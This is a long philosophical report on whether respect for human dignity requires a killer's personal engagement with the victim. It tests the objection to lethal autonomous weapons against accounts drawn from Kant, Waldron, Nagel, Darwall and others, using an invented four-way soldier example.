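# Does human dignity require personal engagement with those whose deaths are being decided?

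## The question, the terms and an example

Some philosophers and lawyers who write about war hold that human dignity and respect for persons require "a direct and personal engagement" with anyone affected by a life-and-death decision. On this view, whoever decides to kill a person must treat that person as a subject, someone with a life of his own to lose, and a machine cannot do so. The philosopher Richard Dean used the quoted phrase in 2022 without defending the claim. He mentioned it as something that opponents of autonomous weapons would not have to prove if they relied on Robert Sparrow's argument, which appeals to what the public finds disrespectful. Dean's phrase still states the claim well, and the best-known objection to killing by autonomous weapons depends on some version of it.

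The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, has for years urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that it did so again in November 2026, when a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without binding rules. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about autonomous weapons, and left open whether it will bind states. The ICRC also warns that such weapons behave unpredictably and may harm civilians as a result. Dignity is a separate ground for concern and needs its own argument.

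### Two questions

The claim raises two separate questions. The first is whether respect for persons requires personal engagement with those whose deaths are being decided, which this report calls the engagement requirement. The second is whether killing by machine breaches that requirement. Someone may accept the requirement but deny the breach, arguing that a human commander released the weapon and that the commander's engagement is what counts. Someone else may agree that machines engage with nobody but see no wrong in that, because they think respect never required engagement.

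A person who answers yes to both questions must also account for artillery, because its crews do not engage with the people they shell either. The requirement therefore rules out much of ordinary warfare, unless its defenders can interpret it in a way that permits artillery but forbids autonomous weapons.

The questions also call for different kinds of support. Facts about software, sensors and chains of command can help settle whether a given weapon breaches the requirement, but they cannot show that the requirement exists, which is a matter for moral argument.

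### Dignity and respect

Human dignity here means the worth or standing that every person has simply as a person, and that others must respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), "dignity" long referred to the high rank that set aristocrats, office-holders and senior clergy above everyone else. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant attributed dignity to all persons, whom he described as "exalted above all price". On the most common reading of Kant, this worth does not depend on anyone's needs or wishes, nobody earns or loses it, and nothing else of value can replace the person who has it.

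The second-to-last of those features matters a great deal in war. An enemy combatant is liable to attack, meaning that he has done or become something that removes his claim not to be attacked. If liability also removed his dignity, no way of killing him could disrespect him, and dignity could not require personal engagement with him. Some philosophers think people can forfeit respect by committing terrible crimes. Others, including Thomas Hill, hold that even a torturer who has forfeited his freedom, and perhaps his life, is still a person and is owed respect. An ordinary conscript has committed no crime, so the case that he keeps his dignity is stronger.

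The word "respect" also needs care, because it names two attitudes, which Stephen Darwall distinguished in a 1977 paper. Recognition respect is giving proper weight, in deciding how to act, to some fact about a thing or a person, and keeping one's conduct within the limits that fact imposes. Everyone is owed this respect equally as a person. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone, chiefly for their character, and people deserve it to very different degrees. A sniper may despise an enemy who has shot prisoners, and so have no appraisal respect for him, but recognition respect still forbids the sniper to torture him after capture. The dignity debate concerns recognition respect, since nobody proposes that soldiers must admire the people they kill.

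Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, does not accept Darwall's division. He prefers to contrast hierarchical respect, which he takes to be older and more fundamental, with the egalitarian respect that the Enlightenment introduced. The choice seems to matter little for killing in war, because a soldier could claim equal respect from his killer under either scheme.

The definition of recognition respect matters more, because it concerns how someone deliberates. This gives the engagement requirement some support, since if nobody deliberates about killing a man, it is hard to see who could have given weight to his being a person. But an officer can give weight to the personhood of everyone in an enemy trench without thinking about any one of them in particular. He does so when he refuses to use poison gas, orders his troops to accept surrenders, or calls off an attack because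 the trench is not worth the lives in it. Darwall's definition does not require that the deliberation concern one individual, let alone that the individual be aware of it, so anyone who adds engagement to recognition respect has to argue for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out two disagreements that affect that argument. The first is about what respect requires. Some philosophers treat it as a limit on conduct that forbids humiliating people, using them as mere objects or violating their rights. Others add positive duties, such as trying to see the world from the other person's point of view. The engagement requirement is a positive duty, so a philosopher who thinks respect consists wholly of forbearance has little reason to accept it. The second disagreement is about who or what can show respect. Typically it is a conscious, rational being, which no present weapon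 is. But laws and institutions can also express respect, as a ban on torture does, or disrespect, as slavery did. So even if a machine can't respect anyone, the rules under which people use it might still express respect for those it kills, or fail to.

### Why accuracy does not answer the objection

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how parties to a conflict may fight, already governs autonomous weapons. Two of its principles come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and other military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, also lists necessity and notes continuing controversy over whether machines can satisfy such rules now or ever will.

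Neither principle gives much protection to an enemy soldier who is still fighting. Distinction permits attacks on him, and his death does not count as civilian harm in judging proportionality. The law protects him if he surrenders or if wounds put him out of the fight. Until then, his enemies may lawfully kill him without looking at him first.

Many objections to autonomous weapons are about error. The weapon may mistake a farmer for a fighter, or fail to recognise a surrender. These objections weaken as the technology improves, and they would become arguments for autonomous weapons if the weapons ever made fewer mistakes than frightened and exhausted soldiers do. The dignity objection, by contrast, is that killing by autonomous weapon violates human dignity however accurate the weapon is. Even if a machine recognised every civilian and every surrender, defenders of this objection could still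 hold that using it to kill a correctly identified soldier wrongs that soldier.

Because the objection does not depend on error, it appeals to anyone who wants a lasting prohibition, but it is also hard to prove. The soldier was a lawful target, and a rifle bullet would have killed him just as surely. Anyone defending the objection has to explain what wrong remains when accuracy, legality and outcome are equal.

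### The weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the US Department of Defense's definition. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats that definition as the model of a standard view that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share. The UN expert group's 2026 definition, which covers only lethal systems, largely follows it. A weapon that a human can switch off still counts as autonomous. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that a commander turns on and can turn off, but that selects and engages whatever moves in its area while it is on.

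Weapons in this class need not use artificial intelligence either. Lundgren and Wood point out that the class includes missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines, and they think it too broad for most purposes. They also object to narrower definitions. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had none. Other writers require that the system can change its own programming, and Lundgren and Wood reply that no state could lawfully field such a weapon, because nobody could test it adequately beforehand. Such a definition would settle the moral question by choice of words. The broad definition is a problem for the dignity objection, though, because anyone who claims that autonomous killing as such violates dignity must also claim that killing by landmine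 does.

Because of the weapon's design, its operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews puts it. This is what most troubles those who object on grounds of dignity. The crew of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, may choose the target, time and place themselves.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human, who formally approves the attack. The US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known case. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it combines satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, weighs the available weapons and presents a commander with options. With its help, the joint US-Israeli campaign against Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). NDTV's *'Let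 AI Do It'* notes that humans still pulled the trigger.

Weapons that select their own targets are rarer. Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets after launch, and McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that versions from late 2025 carried no external communications hardware, so no operator could have intervened. She finds no reliable numbers. Ukrainian drones with what their operators call target lock are far more common. As El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes, a pilot marks a target, and the software holds the course if Russian jamming cuts the link. Because a human chooses the target, these drones don't meet the definition.

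### One soldier, four ways of killing him

In this invented case, an armed soldier sits in a trench that his unit is holding. He has not surrendered, no civilians are nearby, and he is liable to attack. In each version of the case, he dies at eleven in the morning, equally quickly and with equally little pain.

(a) A rifleman two hundred metres away sees him, watches him for a few seconds through the sight, and shoots.

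(b) An artillery officer ten kilometres away receives the coordinates of the trench and a report that enemy infantry hold it, then orders the guns to fire. Nobody in the battery knows that this particular soldier exists.

(c) The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft, sitting in another country, has watched him on a screen since dawn. They have seen him fetch water and share a cigarette. They fire a missile without him ever knowing they were there.

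(d) A commander releases an autonomous weapon for three hours over an area of four square kilometres. Its target description is "armed persons in enemy uniform occupying a fighting position". The commander turns to other work. In the second hour, the weapon's sensors detect the soldier, its software matches him to the description, and the weapon strikes. No person saw him or chose the trench or the time of the strike.

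People who call a killing "personal" usually have several things in mind at once, and in these cases those things do not always occur together. The aircraft crew is the furthest away and knows the soldier best. The artillery officer and the commander in (d) know about equally little of him, but the officer picked this trench at this moment, whereas the commander settled only a description, an area and a period of time. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether this is a difference in respect or only in precision. The soldier's chance of surviving by surrendering also varies. He could have put up his hands to the rifleman with some hope of living, but doing so would hardly have helped him against the shell. In (d), his chances would depend on what the designers had built the software to recognise.

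The example of the invented soldier assumes that the weapon works, to test whether any objection remains when it does. An argument against (d) that relied on accidents would be an argument about reliability. One such accident, by McAuliffe's account, happened in July 2026, when a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians after its operators had picked only the general area and left the exact point of impact to software.

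To judge that, we have to start with dignity, because philosophers and courts disagree about what it demands of someone who decides to kill. The next term is "engagement", which might mean only that a human intends the deaths of whoever fits a description, or something as demanding as Thomas Nagel's idea that even hostile treatment should address its target as a person. Each reading then has to be tested against (b) and similar methods, which armies have used for generations. The accepted-weapons objection is that autonomous weapons are no worse than artillery, missiles and mines. Law and medicine offer a further check, since some of their procedures require a personal hearing and others deliberately avoid one.

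Only after that is it worth asking who decided that the soldier in (d) should die, and what a decision by the weapon, if it made one, would lack. Dean was examining the possibility that shared attitudes make such a killing disrespectful even if the engagement requirement fails. The last question is whether other reasons outweigh any disrespect in (d). That disrespect may be a pro tanto wrong, meaning a real wrong that weightier reasons can outweigh, and those reasons could include the lives of civilians whom the guns in (b) would have killed on another day.

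## What different accounts of dignity demand of someone who decides to kill

The argument over autonomous weapons draws mainly on three accounts of dignity: as irreplaceable worth, as a high rank that everyone now holds, and as protection against humiliation. Each limits what an officer may do to an enemy soldier, but none explicitly requires personal engagement, so anyone who derives that requirement from one of them has to add a premise.

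### Worth without price

Kant described dignity as a worth above all price in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Ariadna Pop (2018) explains on an ICRC blog that this dignity comes from what Kant called autonomy, the capacity to govern one's actions by universal moral principles.

Kant's practical rule is that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end. A passenger uses a taxi driver as a means of getting home, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip for his own reasons. One of Kant's examples of a violation is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. The lender cannot agree to what is really happening because he does not know about it.

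Some killing in war plainly breaks this rule. An air force that bombs a town to frighten the government uses the dead townspeople to send a message. But nobody uses the soldier in the trench, because his enemies want the trench and would have gained just as much if he had deserted the night before. A Kantian objection to (d), the killing by autonomous weapon, therefore has to rest on the other half of the rule and show that his killers failed to treat him as an end.

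Treating an enemy as an end requires, at the least, a justification for killing him that takes his worth into account. As with recognition respect, an officer can meet this demand for everyone in the trench at once. It requires personal engagement only if somebody must weigh each person's worth separately. That further premise has some appeal, because Kant held that persons are not interchangeable, and a target description seems to treat everyone who fits it as interchangeable. But a description only settles whom the weapon may attack, and an officer can use one without thinking that one soldier's survival makes up for another's death.

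Pop, a philosopher who became a Swiss diplomat, doubts that Kant's account can single out autonomous weapons. She argues that if dignity has its source in our capacity for self-determination, then every weapon that kills people violates it, whether a missile, a drone or a gun. Her argument works against the view that dignity is a valuable capacity that killing destroys, but it works less well against Kant. Pop warns that Kant's autonomy is more than the freedom to make one's own choices, but then uses that looser meaning to test the dignity objection to autonomous weapons. For Kant, dignity limits the reasons on which people may act, so two killings that destroy the same capacities can still differ in how much respect they show. Executing a murderer after a fair trial, for example, is different from executing him to entertain a crowd. A Kantian can therefore say that the wrong in (d) lies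 in how someone reached the decision, but still has to explain what was wrong with the way they reached it.

Ozlem Ulgen's *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2016) tries to do so in more detail than most. Ulgen distinguishes two strands in Kant: dignity as a status that carries rights and duties, and dignity as respectful treatment. On status, she argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons and weaken the duty not to harm others. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) reports some of Ulgen's grounds: one side escapes physical risk while the other faces more of it, certain missiles burn their victims, and the constant threat causes psychological harm. These complaints are serious, but they concern distance, warheads and fear, so they apply just as much to the remotely piloted aircraft in (c). Only one of Ulgen's charges,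 that the weapons treat people as disposable objects, bears on who or what selected the target.

### The charge of treating a person as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn made the same charge in a 2013 article, *The morality of autonomous robots*, which makes probably the shortest Kantian argument against these weapons. They concede that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that to program a robot to kill a human is "to treat a rational being as if it were merely ..." (quoted in Pop). The argument has roughly the following steps.

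1. Anyone who treats a rational being merely as an object violates that being's dignity.
2. Whoever programs a machine to kill people leaves it to the machine to "decide" on each death.
3. Leaving that decision to a machine treats the people it kills merely as objects.
4. Programming a machine to kill people therefore violates their dignity.

The first step is Kant's. The second depends on whether the machine decides anything, which is a separate dispute. Even if we grant both, the third step needs support, and it is not clear who is treating the soldier as an object. If treating someone as an object means taking a wrong view of him, the weapon can't be doing it, because a weapon, like a rock falling on a climber, takes no view of anything.

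The people who built and released the weapon do have a view of the soldier, and they need not see him as an object. The commander in (d) chose a description that covers only armed enemies in a fighting position, and he may have spent an hour checking that it excluded medics and the wounded. No one would make such a check before blowing up a boulder. Johnson and Axinn also hold, according to Sharkey, that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow the values of its programmers. This weakens their case, because if the weapon follows human values, those values may include respect for the people it is used against.

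Their best support is probably a comparison that Perišić (2025) reports in *Killed by Robot or Human*. They liken the autonomous weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way. In both cases someone sets the conditions, walks away, and lets the victim's own movements complete the killing. The comparison may be insulting because we set mousetraps without asking what a mouse is owed. If so, a commander who did ask what his enemies were owed, and set the conditions accordingly, would not be insulting them in this way. To condemn him too, they would have to argue that walking away is itself wrong.

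Bernhard Koch, a moral theologian in Hamburg, comes closest to supplying the missing premise. In *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, Koch (2022) proposes that whoever kills a human being should at least be aware of doing so, because killing is final and does not serve the person killed. A system without consciousness can't be aware of it, and Koch says that for the machine, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. He has no general objection to letting robots act on human bodies, and says most of us would let a robot surgeon take out our appendix if the statistics favoured it. He locates the violation of dignity in using a technology that bypasses recognition, without claiming that a person's dignity depends on anyone recognising it.

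Koch admits that this step rests on a further intuition and that the argument "probably stands on shaky ground". The argument also requires only that the killer be aware that a human being is dying, which is much less than personal engagement with him. The artillery officer in (b) knows that his shells will kill human beings, although he knows nothing about this soldier. The commander in (d) knows the same about his weapon, so Koch's condition fails only if the killer is the weapon rather than the commander.

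Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for a ban, asks for more. Dan Saxon (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that Asaro thinks people deserve respect before anyone deprives them of their rights, and that those who die deserve a valid reason for their deaths. Saxon, a lawyer, replies that combatants have killed one another for millennia without giving reasons, and that the law of war does not require them to give any. This reply is sound if Asaro means that someone must tell the victim the reason. It does not answer him if he means only that a valid reason must exist and that a person must have considered it. But (d) seems to meet this weaker demand, because the commander has the same reason as the rifleman in (a), namely that the soldier is an enemy combatant who is still fighting.

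### Rank for everyone

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from the old use of "dignity" to mean high rank. In his view, modern societies kept the rank and extended it to every human being, so that everyone can now claim something like the respect once reserved for the nobility. This account forbids treatment that used to mark people as inferior, such as flogging servants. It also suits lawyers, because rank brings legal standing, including the right to speak in one's own defence.

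According to Pop, this account would count against autonomous weapons if being killed by an entity of lower rank were an affront to someone of high rank. She rejects this premise. Bacteria and viruses rank below us, yet nobody thinks that a death from influenza violates human dignity. Those who say that an artificially intelligent weapon must rank below a human being also need an argument for that, or they are merely assuming that our own species comes first. She adds that campaigners for a ban usually appeal to Kantian worth, so the premise would not fit the rest of their case.

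One answer to the objection about viruses is that someone sends the weapon, whereas nobody sends influenza, and the sending could be what offends. Roman courts condemned people of low status to die by wild animals and generally spared those of higher status, which suggests that the Romans saw an insult in being handed over to a beast. But French history suggests that death by machine need not be an insult. Under the monarchy, nobles condemned to death could generally expect the sword and commoners the rope. The penal code of 1791 extended beheading to everyone, and from 1792 a machine carried it out. This was the levelling up of rank that Waldron describes, and the use of a machine did not count against it. However, a court had first tried the condemned man and heard him. Rank therefore seems to require the hearing, and anyone who relies on this account has to add that a decision to attack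 an enemy soldier is enough like a criminal sentence to call for one.

### Protection from humiliation

On the third account, dignity is what torturers and abusive guards attack. Koch gives the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where guards sexually humiliated prisoners and photographed them. Such acts often humiliate people by exposing them as mere bodies, but convention also matters. Shaving someone's head is usually harmless, but it was a disgrace for French women just after the Second World War. If nobody can lose their dignity, it is hard to see what the guards violated. Sharkey reports that the usual answer is to separate the dignity every human being has permanently from the social standing that ill-treatment can damage.

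The German philosopher Birnbacher uses an account of this general kind to criticise the dignity objection in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016). He treats human dignity as an open concept closely tied to basic rights. His tentative list of these rights, as Sharkey gives it, has five: not to suffer severe humiliation and public contempt, to have a minimum of freedom, to receive help in severe need, to have a minimum quality of life, and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. The list includes no right to the attention of one's killer. He accepts that autonomous weapons can violate the dignity of civilians by making them live in dread of unpredictable attacks, as remotely controlled missiles and drones also can. He denies that being killed by an autonomous weapon is demeaning in itself.

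Courts have drawn a similar line between killing people and degrading them. Dan Saxon cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2001 judgment in *Kvočka*, which held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. The European Court of Human Rights considers the right to life separately from the right not to suffer degrading treatment. To decide whether treatment is degrading, it asks whether the purpose was to humiliate and whether the treatment harmed the victim's personality. Saxon concludes that what matters is how people are treated and why, "not who or what is treating us". This case law is good evidence of what existing offences cover, but the judges were not deciding whether a machine may select whom to kill. A German constitutional judgment on shooting down hijacked aircraft connects state killing with dignity much more closely.

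The International Criminal Court's rules, included in Saxon's material, support the other side. Under them, a victim need not be aware of the humiliation and may even be dead. The fact that the soldier in (d) never learns what killed him therefore does not by itself rule out that someone degraded him.

Someone would still have to show what the degradation consists of. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) describes a university that wants to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict building and can send in workers or an autonomous robot. Few people would object to using the robot, but many do object when the targets are human, perhaps because using a robot puts them on a level with vermin and so expresses contempt. The paper accepts this for the sake of argument, but classes such contempt as an offence against non-basic dignity, far less grave than torture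 or enslavement. On its account, basic respect requires only that the weapon behave as a responsible combatant would: it attacks only when militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, does not target non-combatants and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. Apart from necessity, these conditions protect people other than the targeted soldier, so they will not satisfy anyone who thinks he is the one wronged.

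This account requires engagement only if killing without it expresses contempt, which is not always the case. A pilot who bombs a bridge at night may feel only regret for the sentries. A torturer, meanwhile, engages closely with his victim. He studies the man's fears, speaks to him by name and wants him to know who is hurting him, which makes the degradation worse. The account can even favour using a machine. Koch notes that crude weapons have often left men to die slowly and in public misery, and he asks whether more precise weapons that kill at once would be more dignified.

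### Whose dignity

Some of the best-known writers on the subject think that autonomous weapons wrong other people besides the soldiers they target. Dan Saxon thinks the targeted soldier is not wronged at all, provided the attack is otherwise lawful. In his view, the weapons threaten the dignity of the people who hand over the decision to kill. He argues that human beings develop judgment by exercising it on hard questions and living with the results. As autonomous weapons speed up combat, soldiers and commanders will have less time to reflect and fewer occasions to intervene, and so will lose part of what makes them persons. Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator of unlawful killings who did most to bring dignity into the debate, held that the weapons offend the dignity of both the people they target and the people in whose name they are used.

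The difference affects what kind of duty engagement would be. If engagement is owed to the soldier, he has a complaint when it is missing, whatever his killer prefers. He has no such complaint if engagement instead protects the killer's own moral agency, and the killer might reasonably give up some of that agency to save lives, as people accept dull or deadening work for the sake of their families. Saxon's argument also applies to every serious decision about values that people hand to software, not only to decisions to kill. It may well be right, but it supports a duty to keep exercising judgment, which a commander could fulfil without ever considering any particular enemy.

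Birnbacher narrows the relevant victims further, to civilians, because he thinks soldiers know what war involves and can usually opt out, though this second claim is doubtful for conscripts. Perišić replies that if dignity is the intrinsic worth of every human being, soldiers have it as much as civilians do, and that a soldier facing a machine is the weaker party.

Others speak of the dignity of humanity as a whole, as in debates about cloning. Birnbacher calls this an inflationary use of the word, since dignity in his sense belongs to individuals. Sharkey replies that an opponent of autonomous weapons doesn't need the collective idea, because each decision left to a machine could offend against the dignity of the individual it concerns. This is a fair answer, but it still leaves the question of what exactly wronged the individual soldier.

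### How much the sceptics show

Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, argued in a 2003 article titled *Dignity is a useless concept* that in medicine the word adds nothing to respect for persons and their autonomy. If we also drop the word when discussing war, the engagement requirement survives, because it can be stated as a claim about respect, as Dean stated it. But it loses the apparent authority that "dignity" has gained from treaties and constitutions. And if respect for autonomy means respect for people's choices, the requirement becomes harder to defend, since the soldier chose neither the bullet in (a) nor the weapon in (d).

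Another doubt comes from how soldiers already kill in war. Adam Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers facing an autonomous gun would. He concludes that a weapon does not violate dignity "due solely to the weapon's autonomy". The comparison alone can't prove this, because both deaths might be undignified. His remarks about mercy support it better. Following the just war theorist Michael Walzer, he considers compassion towards an enemy who is still fighting admirable but not morally required. If so, the soldier in (d) loses a chance of mercy from the rifleman, but nothing he had a right to. Patrick Lin (2015), in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*, likewise wonders whether respect is a real requirement in modern conflict or a romantic notion, since nobody expects soldiers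 to ponder the gravity of every shot.

Sharkey's conclusion is the most moderate. She finds that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity in several ways, but she thinks other weapons and technologies do too, and she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. She prefers the argument that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. An offence that other weapons share is still an offence, so her finding counts more against singling out autonomous weapons than against the dignity objection itself. She also leaves open the view of some writers that "death by algorithm" is uniquely wrong because the machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, listing it among three possible answers without refuting it.

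Defenders have tended to take up that possibility. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, maintain that humans should in principle always make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. They worry that a campaign built on protecting civilians implies that attacking combatants with autonomous weapons is acceptable. Michael Haiden (2025), as his title *Non-conscious on conscious violence* indicates, places the problem in the machine's lack of consciousness, much as Koch does.

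Perišić takes the sceptics' arguments seriously but rejects the view that the manner of death is irrelevant because the victim dies either way. She doubts that dignity alone can justify a complete ban, and focuses instead on human control. She argues that dignity requires at least that an identifiable person bear responsibility for the attack. She also argues that a human should always be able to approve or reject a target, even one that a machine selected. These demands differ because the commander in (d) could accept full responsibility at noon for a death at eleven that he knew nothing about. To approve or reject the target, he would have had to know before the strike that the weapon had found someone in the trench.

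## What personal engagement could mean

"Personal engagement" could mean approving a death beforehand, accepting responsibility for it, or a good deal more. A commander can accept responsibility for a death without having approved it. Most of the support for the idea comes from the philosophers Thomas Nagel, who asked what we owe people we are trying to kill, and Stephen Darwall, who asked what it is to respect anyone. Neither was writing about autonomous weapons, so we have to work out what each would require of a killer.

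### Nagel's principle

Nagel wrote *War and Massacre* (1972) during the Vietnam War, when American aircraft were bombing and burning villages suspected of hiding guerrillas. He wanted to explain why some acts of war are wrong even when they would bring about the better result. He contrasts utilitarians, who care most about what will happen and would have us choose the lesser evil, with absolutists, who care most about what we are doing and believe that nothing can justify certain acts, such as murder and torture. By murder he means the deliberate killing of people who are currently harmless, such as civilians, prisoners and medical staff.

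Absolutists of this kind are not pacifists, so they have to explain why a soldier may kill an enemy who is fighting but not one he has captured. Nagel starts from the idea that war is a relation between persons, and that anyone who treats another person with hostility must be able to justify it by something about that person. Suppose a candidate for office is convinced that his opponent would be a disaster. He could blackmail him over his wife's drinking, flatten his supporters' tyres on election day, or have him killed. Most of these methods are illegal and some might backfire, but Nagel thinks they are also wrong because they have nothing to do with what makes the man an opponent. Similarly, someone arguing with a taxi driver about the fare should not mock his accent. Nagel uses the term "fighting dirty" for attacking whatever happens to be vulnerable instead of the proper object of one's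 hostility.

These cases rest on an idea that Nagel finds difficult to state and offers only roughly. Whatever we intentionally do to another person "must be aimed at him as a subject", and we must intend him to receive it as one. The act should show an attitude "to him rather than just to the situation", and the victim must be in a position to recognise that attitude and see that it is directed at him. An attacker who merely takes the easiest path to some goal is not engaging with his victim at all, which Nagel compares to a bureaucratic operation.

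Nagel argues that killing can satisfy the principle. If fighting someone always meant that we had stopped treating him as a human being, people who reject pacifism could not object to a massacre on that ground. In his main example, a soldier fires a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at the soldier's position. Nagel thinks the soldier is treating the man as a human being, paradoxical as that may seem, because he is responding directly to what the man is doing.

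### Whom one may attack, and how

Nagel uses this principle to derive limits on who may be a target. The machine-gunner could also stop the grenade-thrower by shooting the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, and capturing him while he is distracted. But they threaten nobody, so the gunner would be using them as mere means. Nagel regards the bombing of Hiroshima as the same act on a larger scale. He thinks it also failed to respect Japan's government and soldiers, because it attacked them by killing their countrymen instead of by targeting their military capacity.

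A person is a proper target because of the threat he poses, and his guilt has very little to do with it. A hairdresser in an enemy city who supports his government's evil policies is not a target, but a blameless conscript who drives a tank towards us with deep regret is one. Nagel applies the same test to people who supply an army. Those who contribute to its weapons and logistics add to the threat, but farmers do not, because soldiers need food as human beings, whether or not they are fighting.

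Nagel also limits what we may do to combatants. Armies should leave medical staff alone because they serve a general human need, and our quarrel with a soldier is not with his existence as a human being. For the same reason, Nagel condemns poison, starvation and weapons designed to disfigure, which "attack the men, not the soldiers". Dum-dum bullets injure people far more than is necessary to stop them, and he considers napalm an atrocity in every circumstance he can imagine. The legal principles of distinction and proportionality hardly protect a soldier in a trench. Nagel's limits protect him from being burned alive, but it is less clear that they protect him from a quick death by a weapon that selected him as a target.

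Nagel tentatively connects this with what we could say to the victim. Someone who leaves one person behind in a burning building to rescue several others could tell him so. A soldier could say, while bayoneting an enemy, "It's either you or me." But nobody could really tell a prisoner that they have to pull out his fingernails because they need the names of his confederates. This helps explain why a torturer's close engagement with his victim shows no respect. On Nagel's account, close attention shows respect only if it is directed at whatever makes the victim a proper object of hostility, and a bound prisoner is no longer a threat.

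### Difficulties in the account

Nagel himself raises an objection to the idea of justifying an act to its victim. A utilitarian who thought that bombing a city would save lives overall would presumably be willing to tell the inhabitants so, and would expect a reasonable inhabitant to see the point. Nagel replies that this is really a justification to the world at large. Someone who treats another person horribly enters a special relation with him, and may have to defend the act by other features of that relation.

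Nagel admits that this reply is incomplete. The rescuer at the fire also appeals to the lives of other people and says nothing about the man he is leaving behind. Nagel could answer that the rescuer does nothing *to* that man, since absolutist prohibitions cover only what we do to people, not everything that happens to them as a result of our actions. But this distinction can be hard to apply. Suppose an air force bombs a village of a hundred people because twenty of them are guerrillas. Its commanders may call the other deaths a side effect of attacking the area where the guerrillas are. Nagel insists that the bombing is plainly something done to the civilians, but he gives no general test for distinguishing what we do to people from what happens to them as a result of our actions.

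Critics also often complain that absolutists care more about their own moral purity than about other people's lives. Nagel replies, convincingly, that murder can compromise a person's moral purity only if it is already wrong for some other reason, so a concern for purity cannot be what makes it wrong. He concedes that extreme circumstances may leave someone no choice but to do something terrible. But he thinks this does not make the act all right, and that sometimes a person may have no way to avoid guilt.

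Nagel raises the most awkward difficulty for this question in a footnote. He says he is not sure why we may try to *kill* those who are trying to kill us, instead of merely trying to stop them with force that may also kill them. If only stopping them is justified, much lawful killing in war violates his principle, whoever or whatever does it. Participants in the debate about engagement mostly assume that killing the soldier is permissible and ask how it may be done, but Nagel's theory does not fully support that assumption.

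### Darwall and the authority to make claims

Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect in 1977, and later developed a theory of what we recognise when we respect a person. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) summarises the theory with the example of a man who is standing on your foot. You might get him to see that you are in pain, which is a bad state of affairs that anyone would have some reason to end. Or you might demand that he move. If he accepts your demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal, because it depends on relations in which one person can address another as "you" and hold him accountable.

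Darwall then imagines someone who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet, and may treat the rule against it as the weightiest reason there is, but denies that anybody has the authority to demand this of him. This person behaves faultlessly, but in Darwall's view he respects only the rule and not the people, because he does not recognise any claim they could make on him as persons.

Darwall's theory is the best theoretical support for the idea that correct conduct is not enough. An army might spare prisoners and avoid napalm because its manual requires it, while its officers believe that enemy soldiers are entitled to nothing. On this theory, those officers fail to respect the enemy even if they never break a rule. Darwall also argues that nobody can derive a moral right or obligation solely from premises about which states of the world would be good. A low casualty count therefore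 could not by itself show that an army had respected the people it fought. Utilitarians can still defend their theory, but they have to start from people's authority to make claims on one another.

Darwall's theory may not require anyone actually to speak to the soldier. He says that a second-personal reason depends on the "possibility" of one person's addressing it to another, and he likewise writes in *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting* that demands "must be able to be addressed" to those they bind. A reviewer of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, the 2006 book in which Darwall set out the theory, thinks he did not intend to base all such reasons on actual acts of making and acknowledging demands, because some demands are simply in force from the point of view of the moral community. The reviewer admits, though, that it is very tempting to read him that way. A theory that required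 actual demands would be hard to believe, because a slaveholder wrongs the people he enslaves even if none of them dares to protest.

Some of Darwall's examples encourage the other reading. When a sergeant orders his troops to fall in, the order gives them a reason they did not have before. Blame works differently, since nobody creates a moral duty by blaming someone for breaching it. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds a kind of paradox between Darwall's claim that address gives people new reasons and his claim that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace raises a related worry and suggests that duties owed to particular people are more basic than the authority to make demands. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall (2013) replies that the authority is more basic, because we can understand such duties only through it. The victim of a broken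 promise has her own authority to forgive the promise-breaker or insist on an apology. Everyone else, as members of the moral community, shares a more general authority to hold him to his obligations.

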